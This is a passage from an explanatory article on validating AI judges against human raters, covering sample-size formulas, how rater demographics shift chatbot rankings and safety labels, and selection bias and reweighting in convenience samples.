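The formula predicts this because, when the same K people rate every item, R equals K and adding items doesn't reduce σ²_r/K. An analysis that ignores who gave each rating will therefore overstate the precision of the result.

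Pandita and colleagues recommend more raters per item, but their comparison also supports spreading the same number of ratings over more people. The two procedures they compared had the same budget and 40 ratings per conversation, and the one with new raters each time gave the lower p-value. A team can get much of this benefit by limiting how many items each person rates.

### Letting the judge rate everything

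A team can also let the judge rate every item and have people rate only a random subsample. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference, and its simplest version subtracts the judge's average error on the subsample from its average score on all the items. If the judge gives 2,000 responses an average score of 4.2, and on the 100 that people also rated it scores 0.3 points higher than they do on average, the corrected average is 3.9.

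*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that, for yes-or-no labels, this estimate is unbiased at any sample size. A bad judge makes the correction noisier but doesn't bias it.

In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Jane Paik Kim of Stanford University shows how to choose the sample sizes in advance. The judge first rates all N items, then people rate n of them, so each item has a known probability π = n/N of human review. Her estimator predicts the human rating of every item from the judge's score and uses the n human ratings to correct those predictions. Because the team running the evaluation sets π, the corrected average remains valid even if the prediction model is wrong.

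Let σ² be the variance of the human ratings and R² the squared correlation between them and the predictions. (This R² has nothing to do with R, the number of raters.) Let n* be the number of human ratings that would give the desired precision without a judge. The design reaches that precision when

σ²/n* ≈ (1/N) [σ² + ((1 − π)/π) σ²(1 − R²)]

The first term in the brackets is the variance if people had rated all N items. The second is the penalty for predicting the missing ratings, which is small if the judge predicts well or people review many items. Solving for n gives

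n = N(1 − R²) / (N/n* − R²)

In Kim's example, a team wants the precision of 200 human ratings, the judge rates 2,000 items, and R² is 0.7. The team then needs 2,000 × 0.3 / (10 − 0.7), or about 65 human ratings. As N grows, n approaches a floor of n*(1 − R²), which is 60 here, so any further judge ratings could save only about five human ones. The savings depend mainly on R²:

| R² | Human ratings needed if the judge rates 2,000 items | Floor |
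|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 182 | 180 |
| 0.3 | 145 | 140 |
| 0.5 | 106 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 65 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 22 | 20 |

An R² of 0.7 is optimistic for subjective qualities. A judge cannot predict a rater's individual error, so with one human rating per item, R² cannot exceed the single-rater reliability ρ₁. If ρ₁ is 0.3, at least 140 of the 200 ratings would still be needed even with a perfect judge. Pooling several ratings per reviewed item would raise R², but spreading the same number of ratings over more items would give a more precise average.

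Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved another limit in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction of this kind can more than halve the number of ground-truth labels needed to measure the model's accuracy against correct answers. The reductions in their experiments were smaller.

A team has to estimate R² from a pilot, and overestimating it makes the results less precise than planned. If the team plans for 0.7 and the true value is 0.5, its 65 human ratings give the precision of about 126 ratings instead of 200.

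Kim also suggests reviewing more of the items that the judge predicts badly. In her example, R² is 0.8 for one group of 500 items and 0.3 for another. The design that needs the fewest human ratings uses 33 from the first group and 61 from the second, a total of 94, which is only slightly below the 101 that a uniform sample would take.

The correction moves the judge's average towards the average of whoever supplied the human ratings. If those ratings all come from one group, the result is a precise estimate of that group's opinion, and any bias in a convenience sample carries over. Kim notes that the method does not solve the problem of unreliable raters. Her formula also has no term for how strict a rater is, so if one lenient person supplies all 65 ratings, the corrected average will be too high and its standard error will not reflect this bias.

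### Matching the design to the question

The right number of ratings per item depends on what the validation is meant to find out:

| Question | Human ratings per item |
|---|---|
| Which of two judges agrees with people more? | One, on as many items as possible |
| What average score would people give this chatbot? | One, on a random subsample, with the judge rating everything |
| How closely does the judge follow average opinion? | Two |
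| Does the judge match a pooled label as well as a held-out rater does? | At least three |
| Can the judge predict how divided people are on an item? | Dozens, on enough items to cover the range of cases |
| Can other researchers reuse the individual labels? | As many as the Spearman-Brown formula gives for the target reliability |

Two ratings per item are a good compromise for measuring how closely a judge follows average opinion. Suppose the judge's true correlation with that average is 0.5 and ρ₁ is 0.3. With 1,000 ratings in total, the estimated correlation, corrected for label noise, has a standard error of about 0.053 with one rating per item, 0.058 with two and 0.089 with ten. Single ratings give a slightly more precise estimate, but the correction requires ρ₁, which researchers can't estimate unless some items have a second rating.

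A team that doesn't yet know how much its raters disagree can combine the approaches. Dorner and Hardt advise first collecting several labels per item for a small sample, to find ambiguous instructions and see whether raters' identity affects their answers. The team can then revise the instructions or the rater pool before collecting one label each for many items.

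## How the demographic makeup of the raters changes the result

The makeup of the rater pool matters most when groups disagree about which answers are better, since that can change which chatbot or judge ranks first. If one group is only stricter than another, the only labels that change are those that depend on a cutoff, such as "safe" and "unsafe". Researchers have found both effects, though groups usually differ less from each other than individuals do within a group.

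### Chatbot rankings by age, ethnicity and politics

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) introduced HUMAINE, in which 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom compared 28 language models. All three authors work for Prolific, a company that sells access to research participants, and they recruited the participants through it. Prolific stands to gain if developers decide they need demographically balanced raters, but the data are public, so other researchers can check the analysis.

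The researchers recruited people in 22 strata: three age groups and four ethnic groups in each country, plus three political affiliations in the US and five in the UK. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models side by side, for at least three turns. The participant then picked an overall winner or declared a tie, and did the same for four narrower qualities, such as task performance and communication style.

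One person can be Hispanic, under 35 and a Democrat, so the researchers needed to separate these influences. They fitted a single statistical model to all the comparisons. When a participant compares A with B, A's advantage is

η = (θ_A − θ_B) + (u_A − u_B)/√3

Here θ is a language model's general appeal, and u is the sum of three adjustments for the participant's age group, ethnicity and politics. The probability of each verdict follows from η and from ν, which sets how often people declare ties:

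P(A wins) = e^η / (e^η + e^−η + ν)

P(tie) = ν / (e^η + e^−η + ν)

An η of 0.1, for example, means that A wins 55% of the comparisons that don't end in a tie. The statistical model is hierarchical, so it also estimates how large the adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics tend to be, and pulls poorly supported adjustments towards zero.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. A model's rank within a demographic group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political affiliations and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first in the older groups in both countries,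 so a test using only young Americans would have produced a different winner.

Ranks exaggerate small differences when models are close together. Magistral was in a tight group behind the top two, and many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable. Each stratum had between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, or roughly 130 to 190 per model if the pairings covered all models evenly. A win rate based on so few comparisons has a standard error of about four percentage points, so chance probably explains some of the shifts. But age probably has a real effect, because its shift was about twice as large as those for ethnicity and politics, and the strata were of similar size for all three.

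It is less clear that people of different ages have different standards. Participants chose their own topics, so Magistral may be better at answering the questions young people ask. To separate the two explanations, researchers need every group to rate the same items.

### Safety ratings of the same conversations

All raters in DICES-350 judged the same 350 conversations. According to *DICES Dataset*, the researchers aimed to recruit equal numbers of Americans for each combination of three age groups and four ethnic groups. The final pool of 104 raters was less balanced, with 49 members of Generation Z and only two white millennials. A rater's overall verdict on a conversation was "unsafe" if they answered yes to any of 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems.

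Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, used these ratings to test whether demographic groups have distinct views. They first calculated Krippendorff's alpha among the members of a group. They then calculated a similar coefficient for pairs made up of one member and one outsider, and divided the first figure by the second:

group association index = agreement within the group / agreement with outsiders

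A value of 1 means members agree with each other as much as they agree with outsiders. A higher value suggests a view that members share more than outsiders do. A value below 1 means the group itself is divided. To test for significance, the researchers repeatedly shuffled the demographic profiles among the raters and checked how often the resulting random groups gave equally extreme values.

Neither age nor gender had a significant effect by itself, and among the ethnic groups only Latino raters had an index significantly different from 1 (1.14). Combinations of ethnicity and gender showed larger differences:

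| Group | Raters | Agreement within the group | Agreement with outsiders | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latina women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

White men gave almost three "safe" verdicts for every "unsafe" one, compared with about two among all raters. White women were divided, so the index for all white raters was unremarkable and did not reflect the men's shared leniency.

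These groups are very small. After a correction for the number of tests, only the index for white men remained significant. Even white men's agreement with one another was just 0.218, not much higher than their agreement with everyone else. Most of the disagreement about these conversations is therefore between individuals, whatever their group.

How much each group matters also depends on the task. Prabhakaran and colleagues repeated the analysis on D3, in which 4,309 people from eight world regions rated how offensive social media comments were. The index was significantly above 1 for six of the eight regions, and was highest for Sub-Saharan Africa (1.36) and North America (1.31). Age had a significant effect here, unlike in the chatbot conversations.

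### Safety ratings of AI-generated images

In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited raters from even narrower groups, defined by 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity, such as Black women of Generation Z. For their dataset, DIVE, they recruited 23 to 25 people per group through Prolific, and 637 people in total remained after attention checks. Each person saw about 50 of the 1,000 AI-generated images, along with their prompts. They rated each image twice on a five-point scale, once for how harmful they personally found it and once for how harmful they thought others would find it.

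The average differences between demographic groups were small. A randomly chosen woman had a 0.55 probability of giving a higher personal harm score than a randomly chosen man, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The largest ethnic difference was between Black and white raters, at 0.57, and the difference between Generation Z and Generation X was negligible, at 0.503. All three differences were smaller when raters were asked about harm to others.

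To test whether such differences change labels, the researchers simulated panels by drawing five ratings of an image from one group and five from everyone else. They averaged each set and checked whether one panel flagged the image as unsafe while the other passed it. They repeated this 100 times and counted the images where the panels disagreed in at least half the draws. In the "bias" category, South Asian, Latino and Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 images that others passed, or about 5 to 6% of the 450 images. In each of the three categories, women flagged 9 to 14 images that men passed.

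The design probably inflates these counts. The researchers chose images that an earlier set of trained raters had disagreed on, so ordinary images would produce fewer reversals. Each image had only about six ratings from each ethnic group, so a panel of five contains nearly the same people in every draw, and repeating the draw 100 times cannot average out their individual quirks. Running the same simulation on random groups of six would show how many reversals come from chance.

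Different groups had distinct views in DIVE than in DICES. Black raters of Generation Z had the highest index in DIVE, at 1.39, followed by Black millennials at 1.30. White men had an index of only 1.02, and white women were more cohesive than average (1.14) instead of less. Images may divide people differently from conversations, or the DICES values may be unreliable because the groups were so small. Either way, a team can't safely use one dataset to decide which groups to recruit for another.

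### Evidence that demographics matter little

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) found that demographic groups gave very similar answers. In the study, 550 people, mostly from the US and the UK, chose between two courses of action in 2,262 everyday dilemmas, such as whether a frightened manager should admit that fear to the team. Ten people rated each dilemma. Men chose the more empathetic action 43% of the time and women 41%. Americans and people from England both chose it 42% of the time. Age groups differed by at most six percentage points, from 41% among people aged 45 to 54 to 47% among those under 35. Results for assertiveness, impulsiveness and control of emotions were similarly close.

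This is good evidence that none of these groups generally prefers more empathetic or impulsive advice than the others, but it does not show that they agree about particular dilemmas. If men choose empathy in one half of the dilemmas and women choose it in the other half, both groups choose it 50% of the time but disagree about every dilemma. An AI judge scored on individual dilemmas would then get very different results depending on which group's answers it was compared with.

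Other researchers have tried to predict individual ratings from demographics, with modest success. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites an analysis of eight datasets in which age, gender, location, income, politics and education explained only a limited part of the variation between raters. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) reports a 10% improvement in predicting individual ratings after adding either demographics or survey answers. But the average error of an earlier model by Gordon and colleagues, tested on the same data, fell from 0.81 with demographics to 0.61 when the rater's identity was added. As *Beyond Demographics* (2025) points out, several studies that attribute better predictions to demographics never compared those predictions with ones based on the rater's identity alone.

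A demographic difference can change a pooled label even when it explains little of the variation in individual ratings. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) analyses POPQUORN, a dataset in which 262 people rated the offensiveness of Reddit comments on a five-point scale. For the same comment, Black raters' scores averaged 0.29 points higher than white raters', while women's and men's scores did not differ significantly. If the Black and white groups are equally large and ratings within each have a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between them accounts for only about 2% of the variation in individual ratings.

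Averaging cancels most of the individual variation but leaves the 0.29-point difference between the two groups. A mean of 100 ratings has a standard error of 0.1, so large pools from the two groups would often put a borderline comment on opposite sides of a cutoff.

### Which groups judges agree with most

Studies disagree about which people AI judges resemble, partly because many used a single dataset. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (2024) notes that language models agreed most with white people and women on POPQUORN, while Movva and colleagues found no clear pattern when they compared GPT-4 with the DICES raters. The paper's own analysis covers several datasets of offensive language and hate speech, and finds that GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama models were closer to white raters than to Black raters.

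*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested 23 open-weight models on ratings of politeness, intimacy and offensiveness by 971 people. It compared the full distribution of ratings instead of the average. For one Reddit comment, two men chose 2 on the five-point scale and two chose 3, while two women chose 1, one chose 3 and one chose 5. Both groups averaged 2.5, but the women's ratings varied much more.

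To measure such differences, the researchers used the earth mover's distance (EMD). It is the smallest amount of movement that would turn one distribution into the other, where moving all the ratings by one point counts as 1. If P_k and Q_k are the shares of ratings at or below point k in the two distributions, then

EMD = |P₁ − Q₁| + |P₂ − Q₂| + |P₃ − Q₃| + |P₄ − Q₄|

similarity = 1 − EMD/4

For the comment above, the distance is 0.5 + 0 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1, which gives a similarity of 0.75. A judge that reproduced the men's distribution exactly would score 1 against the men and 0.75 against the women.

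Most of the models' ratings were closer to those of white raters than to those of Black or Asian raters, and closer to those of people with a college degree than to those of people with less education. Among instruction-tuned models, which developers train to follow requests and which usually serve as judges, the average gap between similarity to white raters and similarity to Black raters was 0.047, equivalent to moving 19% of the ratings by one point. Gender made almost no difference. Most instruction-tuned models were closest to the youngest raters.

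Each text had only about six ratings, so a group's distribution often came from one or two people. The ratings of a group with more raters per text can look closer to the judge's for purely statistical reasons. When Occhipinti and colleagues equalized the number of raters, the order of the groups stayed the same for instruction-tuned models, but the differences shrank. The largest model they tested had 70 billion parameters, and leading commercial judges may behave differently.

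### Asking a judge to answer as a member of a group

A team with too few raters from some group might tell an AI judge to rate as a member of that group would. Occhipinti and colleagues tested this by adding a profile with one or two attributes, such as "woman" or "Black woman", to the prompt. Of the 12 instruction-tuned models, five gave ratings closer to those of the group named in the profile, two did not change and five gave ratings further away.

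The effect differed between groups, which the average does not show. Compared with using no profile, giving instruction-tuned judges a profile of a white person or a man brought their judgments slightly closer to those of that group, while a profile of a Black person, an Asian person or a woman moved them further away. Similarity fell most for offensiveness, by 0.074 for Black raters and 0.087 for Black women.

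If the method worked, a profile would change the judge's rating by as much as the group differs from the average person. The table compares the two for offensiveness, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Profile | How the group differs from the average rater | How the profile changes the judge's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Woman | +0.003 | +0.039 |
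| Man | +0.006 | −0.004 |

The AI judges overstated the real difference for Black raters by about half and showed a difference for women that did not exist among the human raters. Asian raters gave lower politeness scores than average, but the judges gave higher scores when assigned the Asian profile.

Some of the apparent successes had little to do with the group. Without a profile, judges gave an average politeness rating of 0.38, compared with 0.58 for people. Adding a profile tended to raise the ratings, which brought the judges closer to people in general, but only 5 of the 11 profiles moved the ratings in the direction the group actually differed. An experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, in which a small Gemma model rated the DIVE images, has a similar problem. The model's rank correlation with human ratings rose from 0.02 to 0.23 when the prompt described the rater, and the gains were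 similar for every group. The near-zero starting point suggests that the plain prompt worked badly. Testing the model with the wrong group in the prompt would help show whether the demographic details were useful.

### One judge, two rater pools

A judge's validation score can rise or fall with the rater pool even if its verdicts stay the same. Suppose judge 1 matches 80% of the ratings from group A and 60% of those from group B, while judge 2 matches 72% from each. If a is the share of ratings that come from group A, judge 1's overall agreement is 60% + 20% × a, while judge 2's is always 72%:

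| Ratings from group A | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76% | 72% |
| 60% | 72% | 72% |
| 30% | 66% | 72% |

Judge 1 looks better if group A supplies more than 60% of the ratings, and judge 2 looks better otherwise. Majority labels can make this change more abrupt, because the larger group decides the label wherever the two groups clearly disagree.

An AI judge can also look worse against one pool of raters because the raters in that pool are less consistent. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six men and six women, all graduate students, score the same 150 items. They used an intraclass correlation to compare each group's average scores with the average of six AI judges. The judges agreed about equally with the men (0.839) and the women (0.831) on a scale from 0 to 5, but less with the men (0.751) than with the women (0.805) on a scale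 from 0 to 10.

The men's ratings were also noisier on the longer scale. Their average had a reliability of 0.836, compared with 0.932 for the women's. If we treat the coefficients as correlations, this difference alone would lower agreement from 0.805 to about 0.76, so noise could explain most of the gap even if the judges' views were no closer to the women's than to the men's. With only six people in each group, the result is weak evidence about men and women in general.

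A pass against a mixed pool of raters can also hide a failure within one group. *AltRA-Test* applies its test to DICES-350, first with the whole pool and then separately in 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. Gemma 3 12B, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6 passed with the whole pool, but only Gemma passed in every group. The other three judges failed among Latino raters.

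The three judges' poor results with Latino raters may reflect high agreement within that group rather than a worse match to its opinions. In the analysis by Prabhakaran and colleagues, Latino raters agreed with one another more than raters in any other ethnic group did. A judge fails the test if replacing a person with it lowers agreement too much, so passing is harder when the group's members agree more. A judge could match the average opinion of two groups equally well and fail only in the group with higher agreement.

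## What convenience samples do to the reference label

Most teams recruit raters who are easy to reach, without planning their demographic mix. Statisticians call such a group a convenience sample. Because nobody knows how likely each person was to take part, researchers can't calculate how far the result is likely to be from the target population's view. They could do so with a probability sample, in which everyone in that population has a known chance of selection.

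### Whom each recruitment route brings in

The easiest raters to find are the researchers themselves. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026) studied whether chatbots answer differently when a user's name suggests a high or low social class in Chile. Two AI judges scored the answers from 1 to 5, one for technicality and one for helpfulness. To validate the judges, five people, four of whom were co-authors, rated 198 answers from GPT-4o mini, with three ratings per answer. The judges' scores correlated with the mean human rating at 0.557 for technicality and 0.423 for helpfulness.

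As with *EUDAIMONIA*, such ratings can show whether a judge applies the rubric as its authors intended, but authors also know what the study is meant to find. Abeliuk and colleagues report that the outside rater agreed with the authors at least as well as the authors agreed with each other. This is some evidence that the authors didn't interpret the scale in a way only they shared, but weak evidence of how helpful Chileans who want career advice would find the answers.

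Students are the next easiest group to recruit. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang et al., 2025) tested whether rewording a question changes a model's score, and used an AI judge to decide whether each answer matched the answer key. Three undergraduates from the University of California, Santa Barbara, all of them Asian or Asian American, checked 3,600 answers each. The researchers did not tell them the topic of the study, which removes one of the problems with using authors as raters. The judge's κ with the students' majority verdict was 0.92, but all 10,800 ratings came from three people on one campus.

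Companies that build AI models often hire contractors through data-labelling firms. These raters usually train on the client's guidelines and may have to pass a test of how well their labels match the client's own. Such a test can exclude careful raters along with careless ones and so inflate agreement, as can Homan and colleagues' removal of raters who often disagreed with the others.

Crowd platforms such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) reach many more people, but only those who have signed up for small online jobs. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada for *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. About 63% used ChatGPT at least weekly, and they may judge a chatbot's answers differently from people who rarely use one. The survey was open to any worker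 in those countries but attracted too few workers with under 100 approved submissions, so an open study on a crowd platform reaches regular workers more easily than newcomers.

### Voters on public comparison sites

On Chatbot Arena, the raters recruit themselves. A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two models, and votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The models' names are hidden until after the vote, so their reputations can't influence it. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the voters as "a large and changing public". Votes from different months therefore come from partly different people, which alone could change a fixed model's win rate.

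The French government runs a similar site, whose users tend to be people already interested in AI or digital tools, according to *compar:IA* (2026). Publicity through schools and public institutions reinforces this. Users may also write short prompts to test the models rather than to do real tasks. If they do, self-selection affects the prompts as well as the ratings, and reweighting the voters by age or education would not make test prompts into real tasks.

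A few enthusiasts can also supply a large share of the votes. *3D Arena* (2025), which describes a site for comparing AI-generated 3D objects, reports 123,243 votes from 8,096 users. Only 3.7% of users, about 300 people, cast more than 50 votes each, which the paper presents as a sign of broad participation. But the published figures imply that these 300 people cast at least 12% of the votes, and they could have cast more than half.

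Developers can also fit their models to these voters' tastes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports an experiment in which adding Chatbot Arena data to a model's training mixture raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a test whose results correlate closely with Arena's rankings. If a team validates its judge on Arena votes and then uses that judge to score a model trained on Arena data, the same self-selected voters have shaped both the standard and the model.

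### Why size does not cure selection bias

Collecting more votes from the same kind of volunteer reduces random error but not selection bias. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the resulting error. Let R be 1 for each person in the population who took part and 0 for everyone else, G be each person's answer, and f be the share of the population that took part. The participants' average answer differs from the population average by the covariance of R and G, divided by f.

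A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. If c is the correlation between taking part and the answer, and σ is the standard deviation of the answers, the covariance is c × √(f(1 − f)) × σ. Dividing by f gives

error = c × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Suppose 20,000 volunteers from a population of 200 million choose between answers A and B. Then f is 0.0001 and the square root is about 100. If the population is evenly split, σ is 0.5. With a c of 0.005, the error is 0.005 × 100 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the site would report that 75% of people prefer A when the true figure is 50%. A random sample of n people has a standard error of 0.5/√n, which is also 0.25 when n is 4. The 20,000 volunteers are therefore about as accurate as four people chosen at random. But the usual margin of error for 20,000 votes, which ignores selection, is only 0.6 percentage points.

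A correlation of 0.005 is large compared with what random sampling produces, which is typically about 1/√N, where N is the size of the population. For 200 million people, that is about 0.00007. The volunteers' correlation is about 70 times as large, so their squared error is about 5,000 times that of a random sample of 20,000.

When so few people take part, a c of 0.005 in fact means strong selection. Of the 100 million people who prefer A, 15,000 volunteered, compared with 5,000 of the 100 million who prefer B, so people who prefer A were three times as likely to take part. Selection will often be weaker than that, but even moderate selection is costly:

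| How many times as likely people who prefer A are to take part | Share of volunteers choosing A (true share 50%) | Size of an equally accurate random sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 52% | 441 |
| 1.25 | 56% | 81 |
| 1.5 | 60% | 25 |
| 2 | 67% | 9 |
| 3 | 75% | 4 |

These figures don't depend on how many people volunteer, as long as there are enough to make random error small. Having 40,000 volunteers with the same leanings instead of 20,000 would reduce the square root in the formula by a factor of √2 but increase c by the same factor.

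Meng warns that more data from a biased sample can make us more confident in a wrong answer. Meng's example is a survey about the 2016 US presidential election, in which the correlation between responding and supporting Donald Trump was about −0.005. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, would be as accurate as a random sample of about 400.

A convenience sample does little harm when nearly everyone would give the same answer, because σ in the formula is then close to zero, and so is the error. That applies to most of the work Hua and colleagues gave their students, because almost anyone can see whether a multiple-choice answer matches the key. Agreement among the students (κ) was above 0.9 on all three multiple-choice datasets. It was 0.69 on NarrativeQA, where the answers are free text about a story, so the choice of raters may matter more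 there.

### Large skewed surveys and a small random one

Survey estimates of vaccination can be checked against an official count, which doesn't exist for chatbot ratings. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, by Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, compares survey estimates from early 2021 with figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. By May, a survey run through Facebook with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated the share of adults with at least one dose by 17 percentage points. The Census Household Pulse, with about 75,000 responses per wave, was 14 points too high.

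An Axios-Ipsos poll of only about 1,000 people came close to the official numbers. Harvard (2021) reported that the poll's designers accounted for education, race, ethnicity and political partisanship, and gave tablets with internet access to people without it. By contrast, the Facebook survey had an effective sample size of less than 10 in April 2021.

This is an imperfect comparison of opt-in and probability samples, because both large surveys invited people at random but only a small fraction responded, so the respondents had largely selected themselves. A site like Chatbot Arena sends no invitations, and there is little reason to expect its voters to be more representative. Still, the size of the error depends on the question. Willingness to answer a health survey is probably linked to vaccination, while an interest in AI may have little to do with which of two recipes someone prefers.

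### Post-stratification

If researchers know how their raters differ from the target population, they can correct for it with post-stratification. They divide the raters into groups and give each rater the weight

w = P / S

where P is the group's share of the population and S is its share of the pool.

Suppose 60% of young people and 40% of old people prefer answer A to answer B. In a pool of raters that is 70% young and 30% old, A gets 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 40% = 54%. In a population that is 30% young and 70% old, A gets 46%, so the pool's majority label is A but the population's is B. To correct this, each young rater should have a weight of 0.3/0.7 = 0.43 and each old rater a weight of 0.7/0.3 = 2.33, which brings A's share in the pool to 46%.

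Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because the 30% of raters who are old now count for 70% of the result. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted raters that would give the same precision:

effective n = (Σw)² / Σw²

For 100 raters, this is 100² / (70 × 0.43² + 30 × 2.33²), or about 57.

Weighting can make a single item's label less accurate. In this example, it removes a bias of 8 percentage points, but the random error in the average of five or ten ratings is already larger than that, and weighting increases it. The weighted share is closer to the truth, on average, only with about 30 or more raters per item. Weighting is more useful for results that combine many items, such as a chatbot's overall win rate, because random errors largely cancel across items if enough different people supply the ratings, while a bias that runs in the same direction on every item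 remains.

Weighting can't correct for a group that is missing from the sample. If nobody over 65 took part, the ratings contain no information about that group. Weighting is almost as bad when a group has very few raters. The DICES-350 pool had only two white millennials, so if they were weighted up, two people's ratings would stand in for those of millions.

Weighting also fails when participation depends on a trait that nobody recorded. Suppose that in the same population, a third of old people use chatbots, and 60% of those users prefer A, compared with 30% of other old people. Overall, 40% of old people still prefer A. But if the platform reaches only old people who use chatbots, 60% of its old raters will choose A, the same as the young raters. Age would then appear not to matter, and weighting by it would leave the estimate at 60% when the true figure is 46%.

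*Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) shows how large such hidden differences can be. The study recruited 331 German citizens through Prolific to test a chatbot that gives voting advice, and opened separate tasks for six combinations of education and sex to limit imbalances. Even so, 88% of participants had used Wahl-O-Mat, a popular website that helps voters compare parties, while an estimated 37% of eligible voters had. The researchers would not have known about this difference if they had not asked about Wahl-O-Mat. The two large vaccination surveys had also weighted their responses by demographics, but their estimates were still 14 and 17 points too high.

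### Corrections tested on AI data

In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) applied post-stratification to the labels used to train a classifier. Their method, Population-Aligned Instance Replication (PAIR), copies labels from an underrepresented group, rather than weighting them, until the group's share of the labels matches its share of the target population.

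The researchers simulated the labels so they would know the right answer. They started with 3,000 real tweets and the share of people who had called each offensive. They then invented a population in which half the people, type A, were less likely to call a tweet offensive, and the other half, type B, were more likely. The difference from the original share ranged from 5 to 30 percentage points. A representative dataset had six labels of each type per tweet, while a skewed one had six from type A and three from type B. PAIR copied each type B label once to restore the balance.

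The researchers trained a small language model, RoBERTa, on each dataset and compared its estimated probability that a tweet was offensive with the actual share of people who called it offensive. The model trained on the corrected labels did about as well as the one trained on representative labels. Training on skewed labels produced worse estimates, and the gap grew as the two types moved further apart. But when the researchers scored only the model's yes-or-no predictions, all the datasets gave similar results. Likewise, an AI judge's agreement with majority labels may reveal little about a skewed rater pool, because many of those labels stay the same when the shares behind them change.

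PAIR worked less well for hate speech, which was much rarer in the data. It did not improve results across all tweets, but it helped on tweets that divided the original raters fairly evenly.

The simulation favours PAIR because the rater's type is known and is the only difference between the skewed pool and the population. Real pools also differ in ways that nobody has recorded. Copying labels also adds no information, so copies of three people's labels still reflect only three people's judgments. If a team calculated agreement on the copied data, each copy would agree perfectly with its original, making the raters look more reliable than they are.

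Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, borrowed sortition from citizens' assemblies. Sortition means choosing a panel by lottery, subject to quotas that make it resemble the population. They used PRISM, a public dataset of chatbot conversations that records each rater's demographics. They set quotas for US adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, and allowed each to be off by up to 10% of its target. The largest panel that met all the quotas had 145 people.

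Many different panels of 145 could satisfy the quotas. The lottery sets each panel's chance of being drawn to maximize the selection probability of the rater least likely to be chosen, then does the same for the next least likely, and so on. This gives each rater i a probability πᵢ of being on the panel. Sana and colleagues' "Hard Panel" is one panel drawn by this lottery, with everyone else's ratings discarded. Their "Soft Panel" keeps all the raters but weights each one by πᵢ. In both, rating more answers does not give a person more weight.

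The researchers then trained Llama models of three sizes on each set of preferences and tested how well the models followed 75 principles drawn up by a representative panel of Americans. Models trained on the Hard Panel came first under all six methods of combining the rankings, and those trained on the Soft Panel did better than those trained on the full, unweighted dataset.

This is encouraging, but the Hard Panel's lead over the Soft Panel is hard to interpret. Sana and colleagues prove that the Soft Panel's training objective equals the average objective over all the panels the lottery could draw. The Soft Panel also uses more data, so it should be less noisy. In the earlier example with 70 young and 30 old raters, the largest panel with the right proportions has about 43 people, whereas weighting all 100 raters gives an effective sample size of 57. The main experiments used only one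 draw, so the Hard Panel's lead may partly be luck.

Sana and colleagues conclude that representativeness should be enforced when preferences are collected rather than corrected afterwards. However, they drew both panels from existing ratings, so their experiment did not compare the two approaches. Their lottery also matched raters to US demographics without requiring them to live in the United States, and the Hard Panel included people from several countries. A married, college-educated Briton could therefore fill a place meant to represent Americans, whose views may differ. Both PAIR and sortition changed the data used to train models, and neither experiment tested whether the correction makes validating an AI judge more accurate.

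### Raters who ask a chatbot

Some online raters let a chatbot answer for them. This matters especially when the ratings will validate an AI judge, because its agreement with people then partly measures its agreement with another AI model. Suppose a judge matches 70% of genuine human ratings and, in the worst case, every rating that came from a chatbot:

| Share of ratings from a chatbot | Measured agreement |
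|---|---|
| 0% | 70% |
| 1% | 70.3% |
| 33% | 80% |
| 80% | 94% |

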